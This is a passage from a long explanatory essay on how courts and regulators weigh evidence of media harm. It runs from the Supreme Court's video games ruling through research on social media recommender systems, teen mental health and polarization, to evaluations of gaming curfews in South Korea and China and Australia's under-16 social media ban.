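Scalia then rejected the studies because nearly all of them showed only correlation and most had admitted flaws. He also considered the effects they did find tiny, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing or filling in a missing letter to make "explode" instead of "explore". He noted that Anderson had testified in a similar case that the effects were about the same size as those of television violence, and that researchers had found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons and even a picture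 of a gun.

The first reason overlooks the noise and word tests, which come from experiments and can show causation. But they show it only for trivial outcomes, and the surveys of serious aggression cannot show causation. California needed one body of evidence showing that violent games cause serious aggression.

The third reason was the most damaging because Scalia said it was enough on its own to defeat the law. He called the law "wildly underinclusive" because California had not restricted cartoons or films. Better proof that games cause aggression would therefore not have saved the law unless it also showed that games were more harmful than other media. Scalia also thought it was strange to treat games as a serious danger but let any parent, aunt or uncle give them to a child.

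### The dissent's answer

Justice Stephen Breyer also applied strict scrutiny but would have upheld the law. He considered the restriction modest, because adults could still buy any game and children could play one if a parent got it for them. He cited longitudinal studies, experiments, surveys, brain imaging and Anderson's meta-analysis, and listed the published research on both sides in two appendices. He answered the point about cartoons by saying that players act out the violence and the game rewards them for it. He cited several studies that found larger effects from playing than from watching.

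Breyer and Scalia disagreed mainly about which side should lose when studies conflict, and less about the quality of the studies. Breyer admitted that he lacked the expertise to say which researchers were right, so he thought judges should defer to the legislature, especially when associations of health professionals supported its view. Scalia took this admission as proof that California had failed, because the state bore the risk of uncertainty and therefore lost if a judge couldn't tell who was right.

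Breyer also pointed to an oddity in the law. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Court had allowed a state to ban the sale of sexual material to minors as long as its belief that the material was harmful "was not irrational". A state could therefore rely on thin evidence to stop a 13-year-old from buying a picture of a nude woman, but it could not stop him from buying a game in which he tortures and kills a woman. This is a strong objection to treating sex and violence differently, although a critic of *Ginsberg* could use it to demand better evidence about both.

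Two other justices reached their conclusions without resolving the scientific dispute. Clarence Thomas, the other dissenter, argued that the First Amendment as originally understood gives nobody a right to speak to children without going through their parents, so California needed no proof of harm. Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, voted against the law because its wording was imprecise, but warned against assuming that a new technology is "fundamentally the same as some older thing". He was criticising the majority, which had listed dime novels, films, radio and comics as earlier targets of the same fear.

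### Why weaker proof was enough elsewhere

Suppose someone read all the studies in 2011 and thought there was an even chance that violent games made some children more aggressive. Courts do not put percentages on their tests, but this person could easily call a ban "not irrational", so the ban would pass the test in *Ginsberg*. It would fail strict scrutiny, because an even chance is clearly ambiguous proof. The Senate subcommittee's standard of removing anything potentially harmful would support action at much lower odds.

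No court could strike down Britain's 1955 Act for lack of evidence. Legislators left it to judges and juries to decide whether a comic "would tend to corrupt", which they could do by assessing the comic, without any study of children.

The First Amendment restrains governments, so American publishers could restrict their own comics whatever the evidence. The Comics Code could therefore forbid even jokes about divorce, which no legislature could have banned by citing delinquency research. The code was not entirely voluntary, however, because senators had threatened to act if it failed.

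The games industry also had a voluntary system. Each game was given an age rating, and shops were supposed to refuse to sell "mature" games to unaccompanied children under 17. Scalia relied on this system to argue that the law was unnecessary. The Federal Trade Commission found that nearly 70 percent of unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds were able to buy such games in 2004. By 2009 the figure was 20 percent, though it was close to half at one large chain. Breyer thought the remaining sales justified a law, and he feared that shops would enforce the ratings less strictly once the threat of one had gone. Scalia replied that about 18 percent of retailers still sold alcohol to minors, even though that was already illegal.

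## Recommender systems: the claimed harms, the experiments and the rules

California lost its video games case because it could not show that the games cause serious aggression. People who want to restrict social media feeds also face the objection that harm has not been proven, but they have much more research to draw on. They tend to treat three separate claims as one: that recommender systems gradually lead people to extreme content, that they turn voters against one another, and that they damage teenagers' mental health. Someone can accept one claim and reject the others, and a rule that would reduce one harm might do nothing about the rest.

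### Do recommendations lead people to extremism?

In the familiar story, someone watches a YouTube video about immigration and the site recommends a slightly more extreme one. The viewer watches it, the system adjusts its recommendations, and a few months later the viewer is watching white nationalists. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022), an audit by Muhammad Haroon and colleagues, cites an estimate that recommendations account for almost 70 percent of what people watch on YouTube. If more extreme videos keep people watching, a system built to maximise viewing will recommend them.

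Early researchers looked for the pattern in public data. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) summarises one team's finding that channels of the "Intellectual Dark Web", the "alt-lite" and the "alt-right" increasingly shared the same users. A pipeline to extremism would produce this overlap, but so would people moving between the channels because their views were hardening for other reasons. The team could not see what YouTube had recommended to any particular person.

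Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 "sock puppets", automated accounts that each watched videos of one political leaning and then recorded what YouTube recommended. The recommendations matched each account's leaning and became more extreme as the account followed them, especially for right-leaning accounts. This shows that YouTube offered such material, but the sock puppets clicked on what they were offered, while real viewers ignore most recommendations.

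*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), by Homa Hosseinmardi, Duncan Watts and colleagues, used several bots with the same viewing history, copied from a real user. One bot then kept following that person's actual choices, while the others clicked on recommendations according to a fixed rule, such as always taking the next suggested video. The difference in what the bots watched estimates how much of the person's viewing came from their own choices. On average, the bots that followed only the recommender watched less partisan content than the real people did, and the difference was largest for heavy partisan viewers. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting that history after about 30 videos.

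The two results are compatible, because a recommender can favour extreme material and still favour it less than its most partisan users do. The bots tested YouTube only after its 2019 algorithm change, so their results cannot show that the earlier system was harmless.

An average effect can also hide harm to a few people. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tracked the web browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020 and found that fewer than one in a hundred accounted for about 80 percent of the time spent on extremist YouTube channels. These viewers tended to have high racial and gender resentment already, and they often reached the channels through subscriptions or links from other sites. People who did not subscribe to such channels rarely saw recommendations for them. This is good evidence that YouTube seldom converts ordinary viewers, but it does not show whether recommendations make committed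 viewers more extreme.

Facebook may have been different. In 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on an internal 2016 presentation that attributed 64 percent of all extremist group joins to the company's recommendation tools. The figure does not show how many of those people would have found the groups anyway, and no outside researcher had the data to check it.

### Do feeds turn voters against one another?

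Angry posts attract replies, so a feed that ranks posts by engagement will show more of them, and people may come to loathe the other side. Smitha Milli and colleagues found support for the first part of this argument in a 2023 audit of about 800 Twitter users. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62 percent expressed anger, against 52 percent in a chronological feed. The argument fits less well with a 2017 report by Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro that polarisation had grown most among the Americans least likely to use the internet.

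Outside academics worked with Meta to run the largest experiments, on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and colleagues studied 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users, and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not differ significantly from those of users who kept the usual feed. In a companion experiment on 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third. They found no effect on eight measures of attitudes and could rule out any effect larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

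In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its feed around the election, and that the share of misinformation people saw fell by about 24 percent during the chronological-feed experiment. The comparison group therefore saw less misinformation than usual. This makes the experiment a poor guide to ordinary times, but it does not show that the ordinary algorithm polarises people. The criticism applies less to the like-minded-sources experiment, because the emergency changes affected both of its groups.

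Randomising individuals also cannot capture effects on a whole society. If feeds reward politicians for being nasty, voters in both the treatment and control groups hear the same nasty politicians. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want researchers to borrow from climate science and epidemiology, which also have to combine experiments with observation because they cannot run a randomised trial on a whole planet.

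Researchers studying X, formerly Twitter, have since found effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 presidential campaign. The researchers changed the feeds with a browser extension, so they did not need X's cooperation. Software picked out the political posts, and a language model scored them for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for partisan violence. The extension then moved the hostile posts up or down. People who saw fewer of them became about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more became colder by a similar amount.

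A two-point shift is smaller than it sounds, and it does not contradict the Facebook results. If ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of about 20 points, the shift is an effect of d = 0.1, which is within the range that Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out. The studies also differed in what they changed. Nyhan and colleagues changed how much people saw from like-minded friends, whose posts include holiday photographs, whereas Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile content.

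In a 2023 experiment, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on matters such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, but people who switched the algorithm off did not move back. The researchers think this is because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed.

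Because of this asymmetry, the Meta trials could have found no effect even if the algorithm had shaped people's views long before, since they only switched it off for people who had used it for years. But Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm had no significant effect on how much people disliked the other party. On this evidence, it changed what some people thought, which is different from making voters hate each other.

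### Do feeds harm teenagers?

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt has made the best-known case that social media harms teenagers' mental health. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), he argues that smartphones and social media replaced much of children's sleep, play and time with friends in the early 2010s, when depression, anxiety and self-harm began rising among teenagers, especially girls, in the United States and several other countries. He also argues that a teenager who quits social media alone loses touch with friends who stay, so experiments on individuals will understate the benefit of everyone leaving.

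*The Case Against Social Media*, published in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, sets out seven lines of evidence. One is the testimony of adults who spend time with young people, including a 2025 Pew survey in which 44 percent of parents named social media as the most negative influence on teenagers' mental health. Parents see things that questionnaires miss, but news coverage can also influence their views, and parents surveyed in 1954 might well have blamed comics.

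Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's book in *Nature*. She argued that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects he describes and had found small, mixed or no effects. She wrote that studies following teenagers over time tend to suggest that those already struggling use social media more or differently. She thinks the book could distract from other causes of distress, such as poverty, violence and the opioid epidemic.

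In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys covering 355,358 adolescents. Use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their wellbeing, and regularly eating potatoes had nearly as negative an association with wellbeing. That 0.4 percent corresponds to r = 0.06, the same figure that people quote for subliminal advertising, though this sample is too large for chance to explain the result. Haidt and his colleagues reply that this average mixes television with Instagram and boys with girls. They put the correlation between heavy social media use and poor mental health in girls at about 0.15 to 0.2. As with video games, the surveys cannot show whether the technology use or the poor mental health came first.

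Trials could in principle settle the direction of causation. Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments in 2024 and found no reliable effect of cutting down on social media. Haidt and Zach Rausch objected that many of these trials lasted a week or less, when people who have just quit may feel worse, and that longer trials had better results. In the largest trial, Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited about 35,000 adult users of Facebook or Instagram and paid some to stay off for the six weeks before the 2020 election, while the others stayed off for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. For women aged 18 to 24 on Instagram, the improvement was 0.11. If 5 percent of them had been in serious distress, a shift of that size would reduce the figure to about 4 percent. But subgroup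 results are less reliable than overall ones, and nobody under 18 took part.

A natural experiment comes closer to testing Haidt's idea of a group trap. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, and Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students' mental health before and after it reached each campus. Mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations, apparently because students compared themselves unfavourably with one another. The result is some of the best evidence that social media can harm young people, but it provides little evidence about recommender systems, because Facebook launched its News Feed only in September 2006, at the end of the rollout.

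Effects vary widely between users. When Ine Beyens and colleagues repeatedly asked 63 Dutch teenagers how they felt after scrolling, 46 percent tended to feel better, 10 percent worse and 44 percent no different. In British data, Orben and colleagues found that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 to 15. Scientific American mentions evidence that moderate users have higher wellbeing than non-users, although teenagers who use no social media may be unusual in other ways. In *From social media to artificial intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) blame weak methods in studies and reviews for much of the misunderstanding about social media, and warn that research on AI and children could repeat the same mistakes.

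Haidt is probably right that social media harms some teenagers and that trials on isolated individuals would miss part of the harm, but his critics are right that nobody has shown social media to be the main cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health. Neither side has much evidence about the effects of ranking posts in particular, which legislators have chosen to regulate.

### Which claim each rule depends on

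| Rule | What it requires | Claim it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 27 and 38 | Platforms explain how they rank posts; the largest also offer a feed that does not use profiling | None of the three; users should be able to understand and choose |
| Same Act, Articles 34 and 35 | The largest platforms assess and reduce risks to elections, minors and mental wellbeing | All three, as risks to investigate |
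| Same Act, Article 40 | The largest platforms give approved researchers access to data | None; it would help to test all three |
| New York SAFE for Kids Act, 2024 | No "addictive feed" for under-18s without a parent's consent | Harm to teenagers |
| California SB 976, 2024 | Much the same | Harm to teenagers |

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is an evidence-generating rule, one that makes firms test, report, disclose or give access to data so that regulators learn about a risk. It covers platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to apply for non-public data. The Act can also support tougher action. In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations broke the law because the company had not adequately addressed the risk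 of compulsive use.

The American laws impose restrictions directly. In September 2026 California went further with a law that, according to Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*, bars companies from offering teenagers personalised accounts with addictive features. These laws rest on the assumption that the recommender itself does the damage. In the 2020 experiment, the chronological feed reduced the time adults spent on Facebook and Instagram, which would help teenagers if time is the problem. But it also showed people more untrustworthy content, and the experiment did not report effects on teenagers' mood. Teenagers could find posts about their classmates' parties just as painful in a chronological feed.

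### What judges and juries have decided

How much of this evidence a state needs depends on whether a personalised feed counts as speech. If it does, the state may have to meet the demanding test that California's video games law failed. In the summer of 2026 a federal judge again refused to block California's SB 976, reasoning that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not protected speech (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026). Meta told the courts that the restrictions would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable" (MediaPost, *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations*, 2026).

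Mackey (2026), in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, makes a better argument against the law on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Mackey argues that the posts in a feed are other people's speech, and that the law stops teenagers from receiving them as recommendations unless a parent agrees. The mirror comparison does not answer this argument.

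Other courts are also giving states more freedom to regulate. In June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld an Ohio law restricting minors' use of social media. Techdirt, a blog that opposes such laws, complained that the opinion opened with frightening stories and left out contrary evidence.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had been negligent in designing their platforms. Kaley G.M., a 20-year-old woman, had sued over harm she suffered as a child. Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that the jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. Damages came to $6 million, of which Meta owes $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million, according to Reuters' *Meta, Google lose US case over social media harm to kids* (2026). The case is a test for thousands of similar ones in California.

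The jury had to decide whether each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing her harm. In California, a substantial factor must contribute more than trivially to the harm but need not be its only cause, so a difficult childhood and a badly designed app can both have caused it. Meta pointed to her troubled home life, and after the verdict it said that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", as Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports. One juror said they wanted the companies "to feel it", and another said they had stuck to the law as the court presented it.

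A verdict like this is compatible with an average effect close to zero, since an app can seriously harm one person in a hundred and not harm the rest. So it cannot establish that feeds harm teenagers in general, although many people took it that way. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects that the verdicts assume a kind of addiction that researchers dispute. It also objects that the lawyers relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects to get around Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post. The line between design and content is hard to draw, because infinite scroll does seem to be a design choice but would hook nobody if the posts were dull.

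The trial judge refused the companies a new trial in June, according to *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (Sunil, 2026). Meta appealed in July. In August a federal appeals court let about 2,400 other suits proceed without ruling on Section 230, according to *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The states' case against Meta went to trial on 18 August 2026 and ended eight days later in a settlement. The judge signed the agreement the same day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* reports that Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large platforms adopt comparable protections. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative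 $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes for under-18s, including default time limits, hidden like counts, a ban on cosmetic-surgery filters and the option of a feed without personalisation. An independent auditor will have wide access to Meta's information and may take concerns to the states.

Because the parties settled, the court never ruled on whether Instagram's design had harmed teenagers in general. The suits by individuals and school districts continue. In late October, Meta and Snap, which makes Snapchat, faced the second trial with an individual plaintiff (Reuters, *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction*, 2026).

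### Who holds the evidence

Anyone with a projector could test James Vicary's claim, for which he had almost no data. Social media companies have enormous amounts of data, but outsiders usually need their permission to run a good test. A company can also change its product while researchers are studying it, as Meta did with its emergency changes in 2020. The data a company shares can be misleading too. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had shared with academics left out about half of its American users.

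Companies also run their own studies and decide which ones to publish. According to a legal filing by school districts that became public in November 2025, Meta ended a research project after finding in 2020 that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta said the method was flawed, and it may have been. People who know they have quit may report feeling better because they expect to, as the users of self-esteem tapes did. But outsiders could not judge the method while Meta kept the study private.

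Leaked research can be misleading too. In 2021 newspapers quoted a claim from an internal slide that Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. The underlying survey found that, among girls who already felt bad about their bodies, 32 percent said Instagram made them feel worse. That is still worrying, but it applies to a smaller group and relies on the girls' own account of the cause.

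Browser extensions let researchers do some studies without the companies' cooperation, but they work poorly on phones, where most teenagers scroll. Legal access to platform data is slow to take effect. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, open with the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell in 2017. A London coroner found that she had died by suicide owing to depression and "the negative effects of online content", while scientists were still debating whether such content does harm. They propose public registries where people can report harms, so that researchers learn early what to study. They also propose sorting products by risk, so that the most worrying are tested first, and agreeing on the minimum evidence needed to justify a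 first response.

In Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, Matias worries that people who are asked to wait for more evidence feel dismissed, and that others never notice a harm because they cannot see how the same system treats anyone else. If many people pooled records of what their feeds showed them, they could detect differences that no single user would see.

A registry would be more useful for deciding what to test than for establishing what is true. In 1958, for example, it would have filled with letters from the Canadian viewers who felt hungry or thirsty after the "Phone Now" broadcast.

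## What happened after time limits and age limits took effect

A law that restricts a game or an app also rests on the assumption that people will use the product less once the law is in force. Lawmakers rarely test this beforehand, but researchers can check it afterwards, and they have had the chance in South Korea, China and Australia. South Korea cut children off from online games at midnight, China limited children's hours of play, and Australia barred under-16s from holding social media accounts.

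### South Korea's midnight curfew

From November 2011, companies in South Korea had to disconnect players under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. The press called the law the Cinderella Act. According to *Current Status of Internet Gaming Disorder (IGD) in Japan*, the law was a response to suicides and internet crime, and South Korea had an estimated one million compulsive gamers. The same review found little evidence linking any set number of hours of play with disordered behaviour.

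An evaluation of the curfew, which stopped children from playing after midnight, estimated that they slept about 1.5 minutes longer a night on average. Most children were asleep by midnight anyway, so this average could mean that one child in forty slept an hour longer and the rest slept as before. It could also mean that nearly everyone gained a minute or two, too little to help anyone.

The curfew covered computer games but not phone games, which became far more popular in the following decade, and children could get around it by logging in with a parent's identity number. It also caused problems that nobody had planned for. Microsoft restricted its Korean gaming accounts to adults, so when it moved *Minecraft*, a building game popular with children, to those accounts in 2021, the game became officially off limits to them.

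In August 2021 the government announced that it would scrap the curfew. It argued that children had moved to phones and other media that the law did not reach, and that families should decide such things for themselves. It did not claim that late-night gaming was harmless. Parents could still ask companies to block their child's account at chosen hours.

### China's 2019 limit and seven billion hours of play

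In November 2019 China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming a day, or three hours on public holidays. Companies had to check each player's registered identity and log minors out when they reached the limit.

*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined records of more than seven billion hours of play. According to The Star's *Researchers question the effectiveness of China's game time restrictions for minors* (2023), the records came from Unity, a company whose software many games run on, and nobody knew how widely Chinese developers used it. An account counted as a heavy player if it averaged more than four hours a day, six days a week. Heavy players made up 0.77 percent of accounts before the limit and 0.88 percent afterwards.

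An account was 1.14 times as likely to play heavily in any given week after the limit as before it. The researchers had stated in advance that they would treat only a twofold change as meaningful, so they did not conclude that the rule had backfired. They concluded that there was no credible evidence of a fall in heavy play, and a check on the stricter 2021 rule gave the same result.

The records did not include players' ages, an important omission because the rule applied only to minors. People aged 6 to 19 made up 15.7 percent of Chinese internet users in 2021. If they made up the same share of heavy players, a rule that stopped every one of them would have cut the rate only from 0.77 to about 0.65 percent. Even complete success would therefore not have counted as meaningful under the factor-of-two standard.

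The rate could have reached 0.88 percent with no minors playing heavily only if heavy play among adults had risen by more than a third in the same period, which is unlikely. The data are therefore strong evidence against complete success, but a rise among adults could have hidden a modest fall among minors. The extremely narrow confidence interval, 1.139 to 1.141, accounts only for chance variation, not for the missing age data. Zendle told the University of York that researchers still needed to find out why heavy play had not fallen.

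One possible reason is that minors play on borrowed accounts. Fortune (2021) described a player who achieved a rare feat in a Tencent game at 3 a.m. on a Monday, using an account registered to a 60-year-old. Fans suspected the player was a child. The account had passed 17 facial-recognition checks that year, but Tencent still could not rule out that a minor was playing.

### The 2021 limit and the missing hour

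On 1 September 2021, China tightened its limits on online gaming by minors, allowing them to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. The government said it wanted to prevent addiction and protect children's physical and mental health.

Unlike Zendle and colleagues, the economist Zhejian Wang knew the players' ages. Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China* used a national survey of Chinese households to compare high-school students under 18 with students aged 18 and 19, whom the rule did not cover. Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the unrestricted group's change between 2020 and 2022 from the restricted group's change. The remainder is probably due to the rule, if the two groups would otherwise have changed alike.

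Students under 18 spent about 56 fewer minutes online each day than they otherwise would have, a fall of about a fifth. The share who played games at all fell by 10 or 11 percentage points from 58 percent. The share who played daily fell by an estimated 8 or 9 points from 24 percent, but this estimate was less certain. Nearly all the students stayed online, and many evaded the rule. Wang cites reports that about a third of minors used a parent's account, and an industry report that about a quarter still played for more than three hours a week.

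An hour a day is a large drop, so some other activity should have increased. Wang found no measurable rise in study, exercise, reading or short videos, and the students slept about three minutes less a night. One explanation is that they spread the hour over activities that the survey measured badly or not at all, such as talking to friends. Another is that the real drop was smaller than reported. The students reported their own internet use, and such reports match device records only loosely (a correlation of about 0.38). Teenagers may also understate a hobby that the government has just restricted. Wang notes that it is impossible to tell from the data whether such errors affected the result.

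A second paper, Wang's *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming*, suggests that gaming time moved to other phone apps. Wang compared game apps with other apps on iPhones and found that gaming fell while use of social media and e-books rose. But the data don't include users' ages, Wang inferred use from estimated downloads and revenue, and iPhones were only about a fifth of China's smartphones. The paper also reports a decline in education apps, but China had banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects a few weeks before the gaming rule, which could explain the decline just as well.

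### Did test scores rise?

There are two opposite accounts of how the 2021 rule affected schoolwork. *Screen time, test scores, and state control*, a newsletter article about the published version of Wang's study, reported that boys in particular had spent their former gaming hours studying and that test scores had risen "notably". The article called this compelling evidence for digital curfews.

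The newsletter's account is wrong. The published abstract of *Restricting Video Games in China* (Wang, 2026) reports no detectable short-run improvement in academic performance and no clear evidence of more study time, as the working paper did. The journal version is slightly more cautious about compliance, which it describes as "substantial but incomplete", and it mentions possible signs of worse mental wellbeing, whereas the newsletter reported no harm.

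The working paper's closest evidence of a benefit comes from mock college-entrance exams that 19,203 students in the city of Binzhou took in January 2022. Students who turned 18 during the term were free of the limit for part of it, so Wang looked for a change in scores around that birthday. Scores were slightly lower after it among academic-track students in areas with good internet access, which would fit a small benefit from the limit. Wang found no reliable effect across the city, so this subgroup result may be due to chance.

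The finding of no gain also has limits. In the national survey, students' self-reported rank in their year fell by a statistically insignificant 0.17 standard deviations under the rule. A survey that cannot distinguish a fall of that size from zero would often miss an equal gain, which many education ministers would welcome. The survey also had fewer than a thousand people of high-school age in each round. If heavy play was as common among them as in Zendle's data, a sample of a thousand would include about eight heavy players, so the survey could show almost nothing about addicts, though the rule was meant to stop addiction.

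### Australia's account rule

Since 10 December 2025, social media companies in Australia have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, considers that the law covers ten platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. Companies risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. Children may still watch whatever a platform shows without a login.

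The eSafety Commissioner is also running the official evaluation, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as its lead academic partner. It surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, and a parent of each, just before the law took effect, and surveyed 1,021 of the children again about three months later. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports results for the 803 who were still under 16. The share with their own account on a restricted platform had fallen from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, but the share who had used any restricted platform in the past four weeks had fallen only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent.

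The two figures differ because a child can lose an account without losing access. About 13 percent of the 803 children had an account before the law and none afterwards. That includes 10 percent who were still using a restricted platform without an account and only 3 percent, roughly 24 children, who had stopped. YouTube explains much of this, since nearly three-quarters of the children used it and anyone can watch it without logging in. Losing an account may still change what a child does there, because posting and commenting require one.

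*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2026) followed 408 adolescents and measured platform use by any route, including a friend's account or a false one. Three months after the law took effect, more than 85 percent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. That is close to the official figure for use, so it does not contradict the official fall in account holding.

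| Study | Who answered | Used a restricted platform | Had their own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety Commissioner, March–April 2026 | 803 children aged 10–15 | 81.5% in the past four weeks (85.9% before) | 42.1% (52.4% before) |
| Barnes and colleagues, about three months after the law | Ages 12–13 | 86% in the past week (95% before) | 54% of those still using one |
| Barnes and colleagues, about three months after the law | Ages 14–15 | 89% in the past week (98% before) | 68% of those still using one |

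The samples also differ. The eSafety Commissioner set quotas to match the population and included 10- and 11-year-olds, who are less likely to have accounts. Barnes and colleagues recruited mainly through parents who responded to advertisements or were on research mailing lists, and two-thirds of the adolescents lived in New South Wales.

The official evaluation also found that, among children who had used social media in the past four weeks, the share whose parents did not know rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent. Some parents may have assumed that the law had solved the problem, and some children may have become more secretive. Parents may also have been reluctant to admit in a government survey that their child still used social media. If the first two explanations are right, the law has a drawback, because parents who think their child is offline won't ask what the child has seen.

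Supporters can point to a change in what children think is normal. The share who said most children their age use social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 percent. Fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allow. If Haidt is right that teenagers are reluctant to quit alone, this belief might have to change before use does. But about two-thirds of the children said the law had had no effect on them.

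### How much could the BMJ study detect?

To estimate the law's effect, Barnes and colleagues compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over 16. The two groups should be nearly alike except that the law covers only the younger one. This method, a regression discontinuity design, needs many people close to the age limit, but only 87 adolescents were close enough for the main analysis of daily use.

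The estimated difference in daily use was 5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other, which includes nearly every effect the law could have had. Even with as many participants as the team had hoped to recruit, the study could have reliably detected only a very large gap, such as 90 percent of one group using social media daily against 45 percent of the other. Barnes and colleagues describe their study as underpowered. It provides good evidence that most children still had access, but very little about the law's effect.

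Their simpler figures are weak evidence of an effect. Daily use among 14- and 15-year-olds fell from 78 to 69 percent, while among those aged 16 and over it rose from 80 to 89 percent. Subtracting one change from the other, as Wang did in China, gives a difference of 18 percentage points. This is a rough calculation on small groups, and Australians gain other freedoms at 16, such as learning to drive, which could also affect their use. Daily use among 12- and 13-year-olds barely moved, but teenagers tend to use social media more as they get older, so the law may have prevented a rise.

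Later results are scarce. The eSafety Commissioner surveyed families again in June and July 2026, but in late October EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) still reported the three-month figures. The latest data come from a separate study, in which researchers at James Cook and Deakin universities surveyed 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 in July. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reports that 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was similar to that of another group surveyed in February 2024. The sample is small, and comparing different teenagers surveyed more than two years apart cannot isolate the law's effect.

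### Weak enforcement, substitution or a smaller threat

When a rule produces no visible benefit, the reason may be that nobody enforced it, that people replaced the restricted activity with a similar one, or that the activity was less harmful than legislators believed. A government should start enforcing a neglected rule, widen or abandon one that drives people to substitutes, and repeal one that restricts something fairly harmless. The explanations also predict different patterns in the data.

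| Explanation | Use of the restricted product | Similar activities | Sleep, health or grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak enforcement | Hardly falls | No change | No change, except perhaps among the few who were cut off |
| Substitution | Falls | Rise | Little change |
| Threat smaller than believed | Falls | Need not rise | Little change, even among those who were cut off |

Weak enforcement is the explanation that best fits the Australian results. Among children who still had an account, 50.2 percent said a platform had not yet asked them to verify their age, 18.2 percent said a platform's check got their age wrong, and only 7.4 percent had used a VPN, software that hides a user's location. Children could give more than one reason. These answers came from the children themselves, although a regulator has an interest in blaming the companies. Louise Holly, a researcher at the University of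 Geneva quoted by Sky News (2026), said the law was meant to change the platforms' practices, not children's habits.

The government defended its social media ban by comparing it with minimum drinking ages, iTnews reported in *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is fair in that a law can be worth having even if many teenagers break it. But doctors know that alcohol harms children, so any fall in drinking is a gain, while a small fall in social media use is a gain only if the harm is real and large enough. Bilston, Brown and colleagues note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (2026) that reviews have found only small associations between social media use and mental health.

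Age checks can work better than they have in Australia. Barnes and colleagues cite a fall of 30 to 50 percent in access to pornographic websites after Britain introduced the checks. But British subscriptions to some VPNs, which make users appear to be in another country, rose by more than 1,000 percent. Part of the fall may therefore be people who still visited the sites but were no longer counted as being in Britain.

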